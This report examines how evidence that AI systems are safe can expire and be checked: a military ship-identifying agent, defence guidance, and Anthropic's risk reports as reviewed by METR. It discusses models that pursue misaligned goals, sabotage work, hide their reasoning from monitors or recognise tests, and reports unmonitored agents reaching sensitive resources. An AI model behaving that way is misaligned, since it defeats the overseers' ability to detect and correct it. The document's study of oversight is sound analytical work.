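|---|---|
| Claim | With up to 14 days of memory, the agent misidentifies at most 3% of ships |
| Evidence | 4 errors in 400 simulated cases in August 2026, with memories of 1 to 14 days. The 95% upper bound is 2.3% |
| Valid for | Version 2.1, seven named data sources, no subagents, one sea area |
| Expires on | 28 February 2027 |
| Expires sooner if | The memory passes 14 days, or anyone changes the model, instructions, data sources, subagents or sea area |
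| Drift trigger | 7 or more errors in a weekly check of 200 ships that crews have identified by other means |
| After expiry | The agent still displays ships but stops labelling them, and officers take over |
| Retest | Repeat the 400 cases after a change of version. For other changes, an independent tester decides which cases to repeat |
| Remaining uncertainty | Nobody has tested ships that deliberately imitate fishing boats |
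| Owner | The task group commander, who accepts the risk and can withdraw the agent. Only fleet headquarters can extend the date |

The drift trigger is a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. If the agent's true error rate stays at 1%, a weekly check of 200 ships will find seven or more errors only about once in five years. If the rate rises to 5%, the check has about an 87% chance of detecting the change each week. A rise to 3% would take two or three weeks to detect on average. These figures assume that the checked ships are typical. If crews mostly identify ships that come close, the check could miss errors about distant ones.

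The six-month expiry date has a weaker basis, because no calculation in the entry supports it. Richard and colleagues regard how to choose retesting thresholds as a main unresolved problem. A fixed date still helps guard against changes that nobody thought to monitor. It also forces somebody to make a decision, whereas old evidence can stay in use indefinitely if a drift alarm never goes off.

Not every change should void all the evidence. An entry could list small changes that need no new approval, as the FDA's change control plans do. A new subagent is a bigger change, because testing it alone doesn't show how the whole team will behave. If only the memory is out of bounds, the crew could restore a tested memory and use the old evidence again, but the agent would lose what it has learned since then.

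The owner needs real power to withdraw the agent. Otherwise, the agent will keep running after its evidence expires. Commanders will be most tempted to extend the expiry date in the middle of an operation, when the agent seems most useful and there is no time to test it. The invented entry therefore gives someone else the power to extend the date and settles in advance what happens at expiry.

### American and British guidance

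The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers military systems that act physically but excludes decision aids that don't, so an agent that only advises a commander is outside its scope. The department has a separate guidebook for AI-enabled systems.

Much of the advice would still apply to such an agent. The Department of Defense warns that test results for a system that learns in use are only a "snapshot", and that later learning can erase almost everything the system learned in training. It recommends further testing after acceptance, with continuous monitoring, realistic scenarios and teams that try to make the system fail. It also recommends certifying systems for particular tasks and adding tasks as the systems improve.

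The guidebook reproduces the department's rules for autonomous weapons, which require testers to check that critical safety features still work after any change. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. The department recommends applying the same principles to other autonomous systems. For an agent with a memory, someone would have to specify that stored experience counts as a change, because it can build up while the design and surroundings stay the same.

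Britain's main policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. According to *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the policy covers digital systems as well as robots, which gives it a wider scope than the American guidebook. It would therefore cover an agent that only gives advice. A later handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre follows the stages of a system's life, which Burges Salmon takes to mean that developers must manage risks continuously.

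Each major organisation in Britain's defence ministry has also appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's AI principles, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. That is a good start, but each system still needs its own owner, because an officer who oversees a whole organisation's AI is unlikely to notice that one agent's memory has passed 14 days.

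### Licensing an agent step by step

The oldest of these proposals, from 2016, comes closest to treating evidence as something that expires. Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, suggested licensing autonomous systems much as governments license drivers. A drone's licence would cover only stated missions and conditions, just as a car licence doesn't entitle its holder to drive a bus. In their example, a reconnaissance drone is first licensed for light winds over flat ground. It can then qualify for stronger winds or for ground with obstacles, but not yet for both together, and the last step is a general licence.

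Each extension would need a claim, evidence and an argument. Systems that learn would need new tests at intervals, after particular events, or both. The new licence could be narrower than the old one, and the operator might then return the system to its original state. If monitoring showed the system's decisions moving away from the intended behaviour, the authority could recall it.

Tate and colleagues expected service in easy conditions to provide evidence about how a system would perform in harder ones. This works well for a drone whose software stays the same, but an agent with memory changes during service, so a thousand hours of good performance are partly evidence about earlier versions of it. Waymo has a similar problem when it combines miles from many software releases, although it knows when each release began.

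Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, proposed looking inside the system as well. If a vehicle hits a tree, testers should be able to tell whether it failed to detect the tree, failed to recognise it, planned a bad path, or chose to hit it to avoid something worse. Tate argued that a system which consistently acts for the right reasons deserves confidence even in situations nobody has tested. Testers can often separate such causes when a vehicle has distinct modules for vision and planning. With a language-model agent, they may have little evidence except its written reasoning, which is an incomplete guide to why it acted. A licence for such an agent should therefore limit its use to conditions and memory close to those that testers have tried.

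## Anthropic's risk reports: outside review of a developer's case

No American authority licenses AI models the way Tate and colleagues proposed for drones, so developers mostly judge their own evidence. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports assessing the catastrophic risk from its Claude models. METR, the non-profit investigating the cyber test incidents, has reviewed large parts of these reports. In its reviews, METR states where it agreed with Anthropic, where it thought the reasoning was weak, and how much of the evidence the public could see.

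### From a pilot to a company-wide report

The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing severe risks, required an "affirmative case" once the company's models passed a capability threshold that they had not yet reached. Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals (goals their developers did not intend) and explain how it had made those risks acceptable. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for making this case. They assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning misaligned actions that the model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They rated the risk as very low but not completely negligible.

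Anthropic chose the name "risk report" over "safety case" because it was not arguing that the risk was below a level fixed in advance. IDx-DR's trial could fail because its 75% threshold was set before the trial began. A risk report without an acceptance criterion can't fail in that way, so anyone who uses it to make a decision has to supply the threshold.

Anthropic issued two more reports in February 2026. One covered Claude Opus 4.6 and gave the same rating as the pilot. The other, *Risk Report* (2026), was broader and included the risk that AI would automate research. In April, Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview.

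Anthropic published its 186-page, company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, with a cut-off date of 15 July. The report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. The report doesn't attach numbers to the two labels, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

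### The August argument

Anthropic is worried about models that do a large share of the work inside powerful organisations. A model that writes critical code for an AI company or a government could introduce security flaws or manipulate decisions. It might do so because it pursues a harmful goal, either persistently or only in some situations, or because it makes an innocent mistake where the stakes are high.

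The August case on misalignment has eight main claims, which fall into four groups.

| Subject | What Anthropic claims | Limitation that Anthropic lists |
|---|---|---|
| What the models can do | They are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed | These capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and may change suddenly with scale |
| How they behave | Expected harm from known misalignment is low. Unknown, severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely. Expected harm from unknown misalignment in some situations is low | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Misalignment in particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than expected |
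| What safeguards exist | They are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or situational misalignment, and "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown misalignment across all situations | An appendix describes limitations of the monitoring |
| Whether the analysis is complete | Anthropic has considered enough threats, and the risk that somebody deliberately builds in misalignment is low | No separate entry |

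The safeguards include automated monitoring of what models have done, review of code changes, isolated environments for training and tests, and filters that block some actions. Anthropic also protects the model's weights against theft.

The claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four weaker ones. Anthropic considers it unlikely given its experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely given experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, somewhat unlikely given how it trained these models, and unlikely given its tests of their behaviour. Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts from even odds and each independent reason divides the odds of misalignment by three. Four such reasons bring the odds down to 1:81, but if two of them repeat the others, the odds fall only to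 1:9. Anthropic's reasons probably overlap, because much of the confidence in earlier models came from similar tests, and a model that recognises tests could undermine both reasons.

Anthropic's case depends heavily on this claim because the safeguards are weakest if the claim is false. If a model were misaligned in every situation and Anthropic didn't know, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

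A description of a safeguard also needs a record of how much of the company's use it covered, because a safeguard has to be switched on to work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's disclosure in the August report that it ran contractors' exchanges with Claude without bioweapon filters for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure, that unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both.

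The August report includes a review by Claude. A model may well catch errors of logic in the report's 186 pages, but its assurance that models like it aren't hiding something is weak evidence.

### What METR found in the early reviews

For the pilot, METR received the unredacted report, an internal review by Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team and samples of test data, and it interviewed key employees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also describes an "assurance checklist", in which METR listed assumptions that its conclusion would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. METR also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report.

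These exchanges changed the report. METR raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor issues in the final version. According to Bowman and colleagues, working with both review teams also led Anthropic to revise its threat models and adjust its training so that models' written reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was to the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might act on a misaligned goal "instinctually", without needing to write down any reasoning that a monitor could read.

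METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the unredacted text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Both reviews grade each claim separately.

| Count of claims | Pilot review, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Graded by METR | 16 | 15 |
| METR agreed or mostly agreed | 16 | 14 |
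| Significant issue with the analysis | 3 | 8 |
| Significant issue with the information supplied | 3 | 0 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the later report, because Anthropic had revised the pilot in response to METR before the final grades, while the March grades apply to the version METR first received. Even so, METR's criticism had moved from missing information to weak reasoning. METR was uncertain about only one claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

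METR had two major objections. Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without examining in depth how often the model recognised them as tests. It also had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, and that evidence came mainly from a small survey of its own employees. METR added that Anthropic never said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count against its conclusion.

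Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's doubts and raised others. One doubt concerned an automated scan of training environments for incentives to seek power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments but that people had done a basic check of those, and METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on covert sabotage, which had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

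METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the fourth cyber incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The incident happened before release, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement, but nobody noticed it for about seven months. That delay makes the record of public use weaker evidence than it seemed, and it is a good reason to think that "no known incidents" partly reflects how well incidents are detected.

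In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February Risk Report and was much harsher. Anthropic had argued, largely from another staff survey, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And it had considered only full automation, although AI that greatly speeds up research could contribute to the same danger.

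METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. After METR reviewed Anthropic's planned corrections, its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion.

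### Why METR agreed in October

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026), addresses the new rating of "low". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The two judgements are compatible because a catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is both misaligned and capable of causing one. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic's safeguards and its alignment training, meant to give models the intended goals, contributed less to their agreement.

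A hypothetical example shows why the reason matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 4,000. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 80, even though the tests, training and safeguards are just as good as before. A case that rests on limited capabilities therefore provides very little evidence about the risk from the next model.

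Models were also improving quickly. METR published its review on 20 October, more than three months after the report's cut-off date. By then Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A clean result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. If an aligned model passes a set of tests 99% of the time and a misaligned one passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the odds that the model is aligned by a factor of only 1.1. The report would then contain a lot of evidence that would look almost the same whether or not the model was aligned.

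After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The cyber incidents also suggest this. According to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would have found the incidents. The August report lists monitoring of tests among its safeguards, so this history is directly relevant to Anthropic's case.

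### What redaction removes

Anthropic withholds parts of its reports mainly because some details could help people misuse the models and others could help competitors. Both reasons are legitimate, but redaction tends to remove evidence and leave the claims in place, so the public version may look as complete as the private one while giving much less evidence for its claims. In the October review, the withheld examples weakened the case, which a reader of the public text could not have guessed.

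A reviewer who has seen both versions can partly fix this. METR asks how extensive the redactions in a developer's report are, whether the stated reasons for them are sound, whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction matters to METR's disagreements with the report. For the pilot, METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers knew the rest of the text was intact.

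In March, METR found five redactions and thought all were reasonable, though it would have relabelled one and published part of another. In the pilot, the only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed from each other and from an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public note saying that it had shared an estimate of the computing power behind Opus 4. Readers could not see the figure, but they knew METR had used it.

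Three of METR's statements show how much the reader's position can vary.

| Review | What METR said about withheld material | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on four AI companies | None was important to its conclusions, except where noted | Check most of the reasoning |
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | It had no large influence on the conclusions | Check most of the reasoning |
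| Pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Trust METR, or not |

The last of these is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion on it would be especially useful.

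*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately about the speed-up from AI. Publicly, Anthropic described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

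The public sentence was true, but it left out the uncertainty, which was the useful part. METR agreed in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason when the subject is how to do AI research faster, but it justifies hiding a method much more than hiding a range of estimates, since a competitor would learn little from the estimates about how to achieve the same results.

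### Matching the tested system to the released one

Even a reviewer with good access may not know whether the public will receive the system it examined. METR tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 through an API, which returns a model's answers without exposing the model itself. A tester using an API can't see which weights, instructions and filters produced an answer, and after release customers have no way to see whether the same ones are in use.

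Most differences would have innocent causes. A developer may continue training after the test, compress the model to run it more cheaply, or adjust a filter. Different users may also get different versions, as the contractors did when they used Claude without the bioweapon filters. The August report adds a further obstacle, because its misalignment section deals mainly with Mythos 5 and a system identified only as "Model 2", which an outsider can't match to anything on sale.

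One possible solution uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. The developer would record fingerprints of the weights, the standing instructions and the filter settings at the time of the test. Because the public has no access to the weights, a trusted person would recalculate the fingerprints after release from the files on the company's servers and publish whether they matched.

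A match would prove that the files are the same, but the servers might be running other files. Some computer chips can sign a record of the software they have loaded, which would give some evidence of what the servers are running. Even harmless changes would break the match, so the developer would have to list each change and explain why the old results still apply, much as the FDA's change control plans require.

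People without inside access could compare a model's behaviour by saving its answers to 1,000 prompts before release, sending the same prompts afterwards, and looking for differences larger than the normal variation between runs. If a change affects one prompt in ten, they will almost certainly notice. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of their prompts is affected is only 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The comparison is therefore a reasonable way to detect a substituted model, but a poor way to detect a dangerous change that affects few prompts.

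The easiest step is for a named executive to sign a statement listing every known difference between the tested and released systems. METR's assurance checklist already applies this idea to other assumptions. The statement proves nothing by itself, but it replaces a vague impression with a specific claim that an employee or a later investigator could show to be false. A sensible package would combine it with fingerprints checked by an outside reviewer working inside the company.

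### Independence, access and time

METR's working conditions changed a good deal during the autumn of 2026.

| Work published by METR | What METR had | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, September | API access for 10 business days for each model, and information from Anthropic | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal version of the August report only | Redact it or veto publication |
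| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | The private report and extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information |

Ten business days is half the time that the EU code treats as enough for most tests. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR (2026) states that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR was not paid for either evaluation, which removes one conflict of interest but means that it has to fund the work from other sources.

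Anthropic's veto over publication of the October review is a bigger problem. If a company can block publication, the public record may contain only the reviews it was willing to accept. Anthropic made no redactions to this review, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check, but readers can learn this only about reviews that are published.

Anthropic has since given up some of that control. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed it to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the company also supplied computers and desks, and has no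 veto over METR's published risk analysis. Anthropic can still make redactions, as the November assessment shows.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. METR also lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor, and Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

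The objection about authority is hard to answer. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous, it could publish its view, subject to redaction, but could not stop the release. Anthropic's own policy may not stop it either. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) records a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the current version of the policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance of safety. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

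The size of the task supports Gyges on staffing. Six people each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost 13 working years to read the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed in the search for cyber incidents. They will have to sample the transcripts or rely on AI models, possibly including the ones they are investigating, to choose what they read.

The evidence on independence is mixed. METR has been willing to embarrass Anthropic, most clearly in May, when it wrote that the report did not support its own conclusion. By contrast, QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. METR's request for transcripts also led Anthropic to the fourth cyber incident before METR had read any of them. But in every one of these reviews, METR accepted the conclusion that catastrophic risk was low or very low. An honest reviewer would do that if the risk was low,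 but a reviewer with a friendly bias would do it too. METR could make the two easier to tell apart by announcing before each review what evidence would lead it to disagree. It gave Anthropic similar advice about the pilot, asking it to identify the evidence that would change its conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. Accountants check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and a good score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, because researchers can't develop standards from private judgements they can't examine. While experts still disagree about what counts as evidence, a trusted reviewer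 is a poor substitute for an open argument. Some information will stay secret, and for that an embedded reviewer seems better than none.

### The White House commitments on auditors

Outside auditors will soon be more common. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House set deadlines for carrying it out on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

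As of 5 December, neither deadline had passed. If both are met, the companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. An auditor hired that early could begin by checking whether a company follows its own procedures, as TÜV SÜD did at Waymo. That would be useful, but a company could pass such an audit with a risk report like the one METR criticised in May. To judge the substance of a risk report, auditors would need the unredacted evidence, enough time to test it, and a contract that lets them publish an unfavourable conclusion.
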